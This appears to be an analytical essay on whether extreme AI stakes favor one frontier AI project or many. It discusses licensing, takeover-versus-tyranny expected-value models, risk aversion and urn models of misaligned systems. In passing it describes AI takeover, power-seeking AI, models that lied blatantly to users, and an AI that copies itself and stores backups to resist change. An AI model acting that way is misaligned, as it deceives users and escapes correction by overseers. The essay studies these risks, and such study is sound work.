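# Do Extreme AI Stakes Favor Centralized or Distributed Development?

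## What the question asks and what can be centralized

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability at a given time. Training one takes enormous computing power, and only a small number of organizations, mostly companies in the United States and China, can do it. For at least a decade, researchers, executives and officials have argued over whether that number should shrink toward one or grow. Development is centralized when one organization, or very few, trains frontier models, and distributed when many independent organizations train them with none in overall charge.

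People on both sides often start from the same forecast, that advanced AI will turn out either very well or very badly. Some argue that one trusted and careful body should control it because a mistake could be impossible to undo. Others argue that it should spread as widely as possible because anyone who held it alone could dominate everybody else, which is roughly the case Elon Musk made in 2015 for founding OpenAI. The forecast describes only how good or bad the results may be, so neither conclusion follows from it alone. Each also requires a claim about how concentrating or spreading control changes the odds of those results, and most of the disagreement is about that claim.

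### What an extreme-outcome belief is

Someone with an extreme-outcome belief thinks that AI will probably turn out very well or very badly and that a middling result is unlikely. On the scale used here, 0 is a world about as good as today's, −100 is human extinction or something comparably bad, and +100 is about the best future people could hope for. The percentages below are illustrative.

| Value of the outcome | Extreme-outcome belief | Moderate forecast |
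|---|---|---|
| −100 | 35% | 1% |
| −50 | 5% | 10% |
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| +50 | 5% | 36% |
| +100 | 50% | 3% |
| **Average** | **+15** | **+15** |

The average is each value multiplied by its probability, summed down the column. For the extreme-outcome belief, that is −35 − 2.5 + 0 + 2.5 + 50 = 15, and for the moderate forecast, −1 − 5 + 0 + 18 + 3 = 15. AI is equally good on average in both columns, but the first has 85% of its probability at the two ends of the scale and the second has 4%. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 92 in the first and 36 in the second.

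An optimist can hold this belief as firmly as a pessimist. For example, the optimist might assign 90% probability to the top outcome and 5% to the bottom one, while the pessimist assigns the reverse.

The table has no entry for who develops the technology. Using it to choose between centralized and distributed development requires two versions of the first column, one for a world with a single project and one for a world with many. Two people can agree with every number in the same two-peaked distribution and still disagree about centralization. One might think a single project would cut the chance of the worst outcome from 35% to 25%, while the other might think it would raise that chance to 45%.

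### Training, permission and access

"Controlling AI" can mean training frontier models, deciding whether others may train or release them, or deciding who may use them. A society can centralize any of these without centralizing the others.

The simplest form of concentrated training is a single national project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) sets out protocols for a government-led project of this kind and concludes that they could reduce the risk of losing control of powerful systems or of someone egregiously misusing them. It adds that the science needed to follow the protocols for smarter-than-human systems does not yet exist, so a project that stuck to them would in effect delay AGI. On this account, a single project is attractive largely because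 it would be able to delay development.

Whether development is distributed depends only on how many independent parties are in charge, so a company with data centers on three continents is still one developer. This can be confused with "distributed training", which is engineers' term for many machines sharing the work of producing one model. Every large model is now trained that way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates where the computers are from who coordinates them. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites but was the only party in charge, while INTELLECT-1 had many contributors as well as many locations.

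A government can centralize permission to release AI models without centralizing their training. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act, now before the US Congress, would do this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, and independent organizations would do the testing. The regulator would not train models itself, so development would remain distributed among rival companies.

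Controlling the release of models is also a weaker power than controlling their training, since a developer can use an unreleased model internally. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, a competing discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before companies used them even internally. It would also let CAISI, the federal center that evaluates AI models, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this could let CAISI effectively ban fully automated AI research.

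The current arrangement in the United States is harder to classify. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is formally voluntary and that the White House finalized it in August 2026 but had not published it. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied in July that the administration approves private companies' releases at all. A voluntary framework can still work as a license if no company dares to ignore it, but while the text is secret, it is difficult to tell how much of the permission power has moved.

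The same CNBC story was mainly about access. Until the summer of 2026, the companies themselves chose who got early access to their most powerful models. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through a cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar consortium called Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could have the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government. By September, a "trusted partner" program let chosen companies use the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described it as one of the most sought-after programs in corporate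 America. None of this reduced the number of companies training frontier models. Open weights are at the other end of the range: a developer releases a model's trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. This practice was the subject of a public dispute in July 2026.

Some combinations, with the question of who holds each power answered separately:

| Arrangement | Who trains | Who permits | Who gets access |
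|---|---|---|---|
| One government project that keeps its models | One body | The same government | Whoever it chooses |
| One project that supplies many firms | One body | The same body or its overseers | Many firms and their customers |
| Rival developers under a licensing body | Many | One regulator | Each developer's customers, after approval |
| Rival developers, with officials choosing early users | Many | Depends on the rules | A government list first, the public later |
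| Open weights without licensing | Many | Nobody | Anyone with the hardware |

The centralization in each row also applies only within some boundary. An American licensing law would do little to constrain a company training its models in China, and merging every American project into one would leave the Chinese ones running. A proposal that completely centralizes development within one country can therefore still leave a two-sided race between countries.

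### The dispute over the word

Specialists who distinguish these powers still disagree about which of them counts as centralization. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, treats western development as centralized only when a single project does the training. If several companies needed a central body's approval to train significantly more capable AI, Hadshar and Davidson would still count them as multiple projects, and would count this arrangement among the better versions of a multi-project world.

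Aaron Scher, who criticized the note in an online exchange with Davidson, thinks this draws the line in the wrong place. Davidson suggested that one responsible company might produce convincing evidence that standard training methods yield AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Scher replied that if the government then stopped the other companies from building more capable systems, that would be "centralization along many axes". In his view, rules strict enough to make many projects safe must include a central process for deciding who may train which models and how, so a safe world with many projects would also be centralized.

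This is partly a disagreement about a label, but each side's choice of label follows from what it fears. Scher worries about the number of dangerous training runs, and a regulator who can forbid a run cuts that number about as well as a merger would. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about power concentration, in which a small group gains control over others who can no longer check or reverse it. For that risk, the difference between a regulator and a merger is large. Under a regulator, several companies still own working models, compete for customers, and employ people with the skill to notice if a rival or the government is abusing its position. A single project removes all of that. The difference shrinks if the government that issues the licenses also picks who may use the models, because a company that depends on officials for both its license and its customers is a poor check on them.

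The narrow usage of "centralization" loses less information, because licensing and restricted access already have their own names. If the word covers all three powers, an argument for a safety regulator can be counted as an argument for a national monopoly.

### The control problem and the political problem

Concentrating any of these powers could reduce one danger and worsen another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), divides the long-term difficulties of very advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people and institutions that such AI empowers use it for the common good.

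Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. If a dictator's AI obeys him perfectly, he has no control problem, but everyone else has a severe political one. If an elected and accountable body builds a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, it has failed at control however good its politics. The 35% on the worst outcome in the table above could consist of 30 points for loss of control and 5 for tyranny, or the reverse, so two people could agree on the total and fear mostly different events.

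Bostrom's subject is openness, mainly the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. He expects it to increase the number of groups with something close to the best AI. He thinks that looks bad for the control problem, because a leading developer with rivals close behind has less room to stop and install safeguards. But it helps with the political problem, because a single developer is less likely to be able to monopolize the benefits. Openness can therefore help with one problem while making the other worse, and whether someone favors it will depend on which problem they think is harder.

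The political effects of openness are also uncertain. Nobody knew in 2017 whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, and Bostrom left the effect on existing powers ambiguous. If everyone has the same algorithms, he argues, computing power decides who leads, and influence goes to those who already have money or a state behind them. But if there is already plenty of hardware and only one final idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to what others have shared and leap ahead. Openness would then raise the chance of a few people gaining control of the future.

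### Why a singleton need not mean rule by a few

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is broader than the end point that opponents of centralization often picture, in which a tiny group rules the world. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favored each other and enforced it together. The inhabitants of a singleton could pursue very different goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and could choose its policies through elected representatives.

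All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that no single state could safely leave. So, as Bostrom later pointed out, a person can consistently want a singleton and oppose letting a small group capture the future. A few people could also rule the world without a singleton, for instance if it were divided among five rival dictatorships.

The definition establishes only that a broadly governed singleton is possible. Whether one company's or one government's lead in AI would produce a democratic republic or a tyranny depends on who holds the lead and what restrains them along the way. Bostrom acknowledges that a bad singleton, with no neighbors and good enough surveillance, might last forever. When an ordinary state goes wrong, its people can leave, its neighbors can outcompete it or intervene, and reformers can point to better societies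 elsewhere. Centralized development also requires much less concentration of power than a singleton does. For example, a single Western AI project that answered to courts and a legislature would be centralized, but it would not be a singleton in a world that still contained China.

### The mechanisms in dispute

A few mechanisms connect extreme stakes to the question of who should control AI. More projects mean more chances of both a fatal failure and a success that protects everyone, though projects with a shared flaw may fail together. Independent groups may act too readily when any one of them can act alone (the unilateralist's curse), and rivals may race each other. Wide access to finished models helps both attackers and defenders, while narrow control can let a small group entrench itself.

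## What extreme stakes imply for a rational choice

Choosing between centralized and distributed development means choosing between two gambles, since nobody knows how either would turn out. The usual way to compare gambles is by expected value, which is the average in the table of forecasts above. For outcomes with values x₁, x₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

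Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is p₁(x₁ − E)² + p₂(x₂ − E)² + …. Someone who cares only about expected value can ignore variance, however extreme the outcomes are.

### Why higher stakes leave the ranking unchanged

Suppose someone concludes that the good and bad outcomes of AI all matter a thousand times more than they had thought. Each value x in the expected-value sum becomes kx, with k = 1,000, so the expected value of an option becomes p₁kx₁ + p₂kx₂ + … = kE. If centralized development had the higher expected value before, so that E(C) > E(D), it still does, because kE(C) > kE(D) for any positive k. The same holds if distributed development had the higher expected value. Both variances grow by a factor of k², so the riskier option remains riskier.

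The gap between the options, E(C) − E(D), grows by a factor of k. High stakes are therefore a good reason to spend more on finding out which arrangement is better and to accept larger costs in setting it up, but they do not favor either arrangement.

The ranking of centralized and distributed development can change if only the worst outcomes, or only the best, become more extreme. Someone who decides that the worst outcomes are ten times worse than they had thought, and the best outcomes no better, should move toward whichever option makes the worst outcomes less likely, but they still need to judge which option that is.

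Arguments from extreme stakes to a policy usually contain a further premise of this kind. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, starts from a two-peaked forecast and concludes that researchers trying to make AI pursue human aims would do better to ignore an approach that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails. This conclusion also depends on Worley's assumption that ignoring a good approach causes only a delay, which is minor compared with a catastrophe. If one developer's caution let a careless rival finish first, excessive caution could be as harmful as recklessness, even though the forecast would still have two peaks.

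### An example with takeover and tyranny

The following probabilities are invented, on the assumption that a single project would be better at preventing an AI takeover but more likely to end in a lasting tyranny.

| | AI takeover | Lasting tyranny | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 10% | 15% | 75% |
| Distributed | 20% | 5% | 75% |

Let a good outcome be worth 1, a takeover 0, and a tyranny t. The expected values are 0.75 + 0.15t for centralized development and 0.75 + 0.05t for distributed development, a difference of 0.10t. Centralized development therefore has the higher expected value if tyranny is better than takeover (t > 0), and distributed development does if tyranny is worse (t < 0). At t = 0.2 the expected values are 0.78 and 0.76, and at t = −1 they are 0.60 and 0.70.

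The result is this simple only because both arrangements have the same chance of a good outcome. If centralized development had a 12% chance of takeover and a 73% chance of a good outcome, it would be the better choice only for t above 0.2.

People disagree about the sign of t. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that a takeover by a person or small group could plausibly be worse than one by an AI. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would, partly because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people are. The forum version adds that seizing power is evidence of bad values, and that we are more uncertain about the values of AI systems than about those of people. Learning that an AI had taken over should therefore lower our opinion of it sharply, perhaps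 below our opinion of a human usurper. One commenter there recalled that several people had previously considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

Tyrannies also vary in value. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi point out that a permanent dictator's world could be anywhere from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. The t in the example must therefore be an average over these possibilities, and a small chance of a hellish one can outweigh the rest. If nine tyrannies in ten are worth 0.3 and the tenth is worth −5, then t = 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23, even though most tyrannies are better than takeover.

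Good outcomes also differ in value, and in an example from MacAskill and Assadi, this difference determines which choice is better. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. If an undamaged future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone following Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still create the government.

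A defender of the rule could reply that the 5% loss would never happen, because any civilization that survived would end up close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy", the claim that futures fall into one cluster of little value and another of high value, whatever anyone does. They reject it for two reasons. First, groups with different aims may divide the future's resources, so the total value could land anywhere between the clusters. Second, someone who is unsure whether futures cluster this way should average a two-cluster forecast with a smoother one, which gives some probability to outcomes in between. They acknowledge that the second argument would fail if the best outcomes were far better on the theories that predict two clusters than on the others, but they find little reason to think so. A person who expects either catastrophe or success can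 therefore still care a great deal about how good the success is.

### Whose values shape the future

The value of a surviving civilization may depend on who has power in it. Suppose one person in ten has good values, meaning they would use power to make the future go well. Power goes either to one random person or to everyone equally. Let s be the share of power held by people with good values. With one ruler, s is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. With equal shares, s is always 0.1. The average of s is the same in both cases, so which is better depends on how the civilization's value changes with s. The table adds a middle case in which ten random people share power equally.

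| Value of the future | One random person | Ten random people | Everyone equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to s | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Square root of s | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1 if s is over half, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0 |

In the middle row, a tenth of the power is enough for about a third of the possible value, so a certain tenth is better than a gamble on having everything. In the bottom row, a minority with good values achieves nothing, so the only real hope is that chance gives people with good values a larger share of power. By Jensen's inequality, variance in s lowers expected value if returns to s are diminishing and raises it if they are increasing.

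The middle row is close to the world that the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill hope for in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and that most people probably won't agree on which ones. But if some people do, they might get much of what they want by trading with the rest. For example, a majority with ordinary moral views might want to make the Milky Way a pleasant home for everyone, while a utilitarian minority might want as much total happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the utilitarians took the other galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Advanced AI could help find such deals and enforce contracts that nobody could break.

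Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentration of power as an obstacle to this, since a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views. That is true, but a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually large proportion of such people, which is why every entry in the table's top row is the same. Concentration is harmful in this model because it makes that proportion more variable and because trade gives diminishing returns to power. Without diminishing returns, the objection to concentration would need another basis, such as the likelihood that people who seek power have worse values than average.

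Trade may produce less value than the middle row indicates. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gains would be small if the main groups all cared about the far future, always wanted more resources, and each wanted to use them in its own particular way. For example, two groups that want to devote the universe to worshiping different gods have little to offer each other. Bargainers could also make threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a rival who does care gives up resources. On moral views that count bad things more heavily than good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value. A world with many bargainers has more opportunities for such threats than a world with one ruler.

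Spreading power also does not guarantee trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that only a minority values highly, which would move the world from the middle row toward the bottom one. Equal power might therefore be worth 0.32 if the constitution lets minorities pursue what they value, and close to nothing if it does not.

Assuming a random ruler overstates the case for concentration if ambitious people have worse values than average, and understates it if a society can choose its rulers well. In the square-root case, sole rule beats equal sharing only if the selection method picks someone with good values more than 32% of the time, over three times the rate in the population. In the proportional case, it only has to do so more than 10% of the time.

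An argument for spreading power needs a further step to support spreading development. Five rival companies would count as distributed development, but if their owners ended up running the world, the result would be closer to the table's "ten random people" case than to equality. In the square-root row, rule by ten people achieves more than two-thirds of the benefit of including everyone, which is encouraging for a world of several companies. However, that figure assumes the rulers' values are independent, and the heads of AI companies may have a lot in common. A single project accountable to a whole electorate could spread power more widely than the five companies together.

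### Aversion to risk

Many people would turn down a gamble even if it had the higher expected value. Whether they should therefore choose the more cautious arrangement depends on the kind of caution they have.

Economists usually explain risk aversion by the diminishing value of wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% annual chance of ending humanity. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times average annual consumption. The planner should stop the AI when that ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

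How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption diminishes. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner doesn't run the AI at all in either case.

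Jones also considers a one-time gamble on an AI that would immediately deliver infinite consumption. At a coefficient of 2, the planner would accept an extinction risk of only about 7%, since even infinite consumption cannot raise well-being past the ceiling. The gains from longer lives have no such ceiling in his model, so if the AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30%.

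These results show that people with the same forecast could differ sharply over whether to go ahead, but the model has a single planner and leaves out rivals and tyrants. It bears on the choice between centralized and distributed development mainly because that choice affects whether development can be stopped. A planner who wants to stop after four and a half years needs an arrangement that makes stopping possible, while one who would run the AI for 40 years has less need for it. Another limit, which Jones points out, is that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

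A person can also be averse to risk in value itself, even if each extra unit of value is as good as the last. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 species rather than 49, but it seems reasonable for her to prefer the first.

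The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. With three outcomes in order from worst to best, u₁, u₂ and u₃, the value of an option is

u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², improvements over the worst case count for less unless they are nearly certain. Sheila's gamble is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25.

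This kind of risk aversion cannot reverse the result of the takeover and tyranny example. With R(p) = p² and t between 0 and 1, centralized development is ahead by (0.9² − 0.8²) × t, or 0.17t. If t is negative, distributed development is ahead by 0.18 times the size of t. Both gaps are wider than the expected-value gap of 0.10 times the size of t. The order stays the same because both arrangements have a 75% chance of the good outcome and differ only in how they divide the other 25% between two bad ones, so a cautious person still prefers the arrangement with the lower chance of the worse outcome.

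Caution can reverse a ranking only if the option that is better on average is also more likely to end in the worst outcome. Suppose centralized development had an 80% chance of a good outcome, a 5% chance of takeover and a 15% chance of tyranny, with the distributed figures as before. Someone who maximizes expected value would choose centralized development unless t were below −0.5. For a cautious person with R(p) = p², the threshold is about −0.43, so the two disagree only if t falls in the narrow range between those numbers.

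Pettigrew applies the theory to the whole future of humanity. In his model, a billion years of great happiness has a probability of one in 100,000, and a billion years of equally intense misery, perhaps in the service of a small oligarchy, has a probability of one in ten million. With R(p) = p to the power 1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about three in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, although the happy future is a hundred times more likely. A slightly more risk-averse person would prefer to hasten a painless human extinction. Pettigrew does not commit to this conclusion and expects many readers to conclude instead that one of the premises is false.

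A person who reasoned this way would fear a permanent oligarchy much more than extinction, and would resist centralized development if it made oligarchy more likely. But in the takeover and tyranny example, t would already reflect that fear, with a value of around −1, so expected value alone would favor distributed development.

AI developers gamble on behalf of everyone, so it also matters whose attitude to risk should count. Pettigrew imagines a lead climber deciding whether to take a roped party up a dangerous slope when she cannot consult them. Three of the eight would rather go down, and he thinks she should turn back. Under Buchak's principle, someone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew accepts a weaker version in which cautious attitudes only get extra weight. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak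 2019) applies the same general approach and concludes that climate policy should give more weight to worse consequences but still some to better ones.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a simpler principle explains the climbing case, namely that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would explain why a doctor may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient generally is. They also argue that the attitudes of future people cannot settle a choice that determines who those people will be. If one policy would produce a timid population and another a bold one, each policy could be wrong by the standards of the people it created. A more general objection to Buchak's theory is that it violates the sure-thing principle, which says that a result two options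 share should not affect the choice between them.

Their most practical objection is that someone who fears a miserable future should work directly on preventing permanent totalitarianism instead of bringing on extinction. The same reasoning applies to the choice between centralized and distributed development. If courts or other checks could cut the chance of tyranny under centralized development from 15% to 5%, and all ten percentage points went to the good outcome, centralized development would beat distributed development by 0.10 for any value of t.

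### Planning for the worst case

The most extreme form of caution is the maximin rule, which ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Its defenders usually reserve it for cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities, a condition called Knightian uncertainty. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses whether AI might be such a case, using an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, B looks like the sensible choice.

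Maximin works there because only one option can end in disaster. In the takeover and tyranny example, either arrangement could end in either disaster, so their worst outcomes are the same and the rule produces a tie. An advocate can break the tie by declaring one disaster impossible under a favored arrangement, such as by assuming that many competing developers could never produce a tyranny. But the choice then depends on whether the probability of that disaster is zero or one in a billion. Gardiner would consider only realistic threats, which excludes far-fetched dangers but doesn't help when both sides fear something realistic.

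Sunstein discusses the philosopher John Rawls's defense of maximin. Rawls thought maximin was suitable when three conditions all held: the chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options. People with an extreme-outcome belief often meet the last condition and may meet the first. They seldom meet the second, because many of them expect enormous benefits from AI and no safe option guarantees a tolerable minimum.

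In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule a "terrible idea" for most regulation, though he is sympathetic to it in special cases. He objects that eliminating one worst case can be very costly, give up a possible "miracle", or create new risks that are just as uncertain. His *Paralyzing Principle* makes a similar point about precaution, which forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, when there are risks on all sides.

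A milder approach keeps the probabilities but treats them pessimistically. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes risk aversion from ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if unknown probabilities were unfavorable. Unlike risk aversion, ambiguity aversion can change which option wins in the original example. Suppose the chance of tyranny under centralized development is between 5% and 25%, and the chance of takeover under distributed development is between 15% and 25%, with the good outcome taking up the difference. The midpoints are the original 15% and 20%. The most pessimistic figures give 0.65 + 0.25t for centralized development and 0.70 + 0.05t for distributed development. Centralized development then wins only if t is above 0.25, instead of whenever t is positive.

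This happens because the range for tyranny is wider than the range for takeover. Someone who thought we had learned a lot from history about tyrants and almost nothing about misaligned AI would give takeover the wider range, and distributed development would then receive the penalty. Ambiguity aversion therefore favors whichever arrangement has the better-understood dangers, and people disagree about which that is.

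### Keeping options open

If either mistake could be permanent, delaying the choice may be worth some sacrifice. Suppose that in the original example t is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. Centralized development is worth 0.825 in the first case and 0.675 in the second, and distributed development is worth 0.775 and 0.725. Someone who must choose today expects 0.75 from either. Someone who could learn t first would choose centralized development in the first case and distributed development in the second, for an average of 0.775. The difference of 0.025 is the option value of waiting, so it would be worth giving up as much as 2.5 percentage points of the chance of a good outcome to learn t before choosing.

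AI development continues while people decide whether to centralize it, so they have to start with one approach. Starting distributed is worth 0.75 + 0.025q, where q is the chance that development could still be centralized once the answer is known. Starting centralized is worth 0.75 + 0.025r, where r is the chance that it could still be broken up at that point. The better start is therefore the one that is more likely to be reversible.

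The case for starting with distributed development is that a government can merge several companies later, but once a single project has become powerful, it may be able to resist being broken up. AI could make this resistance last unusually long. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes how an AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check them for any change in its goals. A dictator would not need this technology at the start, because ten secure years might be enough to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and those twenty might be enough to build it.

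Distributed development can also close off options. A takeover by one company's misaligned AI would be as permanent as a tyranny. A government cannot merge companies in another country, and nobody can recall a model's weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. Distributed development is therefore easier to reverse with closed models than with open weights, and a central project is easier to reverse if its authority expires unless a legislature renews it. MacAskill and Assadi recommend renewal clauses of this kind for major international treaties, along with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, so that no generation settles such matters too early.

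Waiting also has drawbacks. In principle, Sunstein notes, an official would weigh the harms of delay against its benefits, but the lack of information that makes delay attractive usually makes that calculation impossible too. If AI would halve an annual death rate of 1%, as in one of Jones's scenarios, each year of delay in a world of eight billion people would mean about 40 million more deaths. Someone would also have to enforce a long pause. The pause is supposed to leave open who will hold power over AI, but a body that can stop every frontier training run in the world already has much of that power.

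## How the number of projects changes the chance of disaster

The takeover example above assumed that distributed development doubles the chance of an AI takeover, from 10% to 20%. The simplest argument for this kind of assumption is that each additional project is another chance for something to go wrong. Scher made this argument in reply to Hadshar and Davidson. He compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of all the AI systems someone might build, an image taken from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. Since a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, he thinks humanity should draw as few balls as it can.

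### Counting the draws

Suppose each draw has a probability p of producing a misaligned AI. The chance that one draw turns out well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent draws all turn out well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one misaligned AI is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Scher uses 5% as an example of p, which gives an overall risk of 5% for one project, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Five projects would together be as safe as one only if each cut its own risk to about 1%.

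Ten equally careful projects would run ten risks of disaster instead of one, even if they didn't compete and agreed about everything, including whether building AGI is wise. Competition could make matters worse, since developers who cut corners are more likely to build misaligned AI.

The formula depends on the number of draws, though, and a project can draw more than once. One project that trained ten AGI systems in succession, each with an independent 5% risk, would face the same 40% risk as ten projects that trained one each. Merging the American companies would therefore do little to reduce the risk if the merged project trained as many systems as they would have trained separately. Scher's proposal accounts for this with a tightly controlled process in which people inspect each ball carefully and use any aligned AI for alignment research, which raises the proportion of good balls. They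 would draw again only when they were confident of the result.

Projects may also differ in how careful they are. If four have a 1% risk each and the fifth has a 20% risk, the total is again 23%, but closing the fifth would cut it to 4%. A regulator with the power to stop one reckless company could do that without merging the others. If a merger instead put the reckless company's managers in charge of the merged project, the risk would still be 20%.

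### How one good project could save the rest

In the discussion of Forethought's note, Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment. She wasn't convinced that adding projects was harmful overall, at least when going from one to two or three. Davidson went further, arguing that one responsible company might be enough to make the whole field safe. It could find a reliable way to align AI and share it, or produce evidence about power-seeking that would change how everyone acts. It could also show that safe development is commercially viable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse for neglecting safety.

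The urn formula also applies to good events. If each of five companies had a 20% chance of producing convincing evidence, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67%. Davidson thinks that keeping one of the top five companies at random and closing the other four would make such evidence meaningfully less likely.

He also compares five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it, and expects the five to have better odds. The success rate is the same in both cases, so the comparison depends on whether the two successful projects can rescue the other three. Suppose that any project without a solution ends in disaster unless a successful one rescues it. The five projects are then safer than the single one if the chance of rescuing all three is above 40%.

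Scher doubts that one good project would be enough. He gives a 75% chance that sharing an alignment solution would meaningfully change catastrophic risk, but a company would have to be willing to share it, which would mean giving valuable intellectual property to competitors. Even if the 75% were the chance that sharing would prevent catastrophe entirely, the company would have to be more than 53% likely to share for the five projects to be the safer option. He is less optimistic about convincing evidence (30%) and good practices (20%).

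Davidson suggested that a company might not have to give away its alignment solution, because customers would prefer an AI that could be shown to be aligned. Scher expected that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps none, could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's was not. Davidson answered that many others could defer to those experts or to a regulator. Scher later became a little more pessimistic, after several companies released models that lied blatantly and customers, including him, used them anyway because they were more capable. Someone, apparently Davidson, agreed but said this changed their view only slightly, because a typical government-led project might not be much better.

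### Weakest-link and best-shot cases

The two sides' positions match a distinction that *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) draws between two kinds of public goods. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. For example, a sea wall around an island protects people only as well as its lowest section. With a best-shot good, everyone gets as much as the largest contributor provides, as when several teams look for a vaccine and one effective vaccine is enough.

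In the weakest-link case, one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster. In the best-shot case, one aligned system is enough to prevent it, so disaster happens only if every project fails. If each of n projects has a chance p of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is p^n. The table uses p = 5% and includes a case between these two.

| Number of projects | Disaster if any project fails | Disaster if two fail, or a lone project does | Disaster only if all fail |
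|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 | 40% | 8.6% | 1 in 10 trillion |

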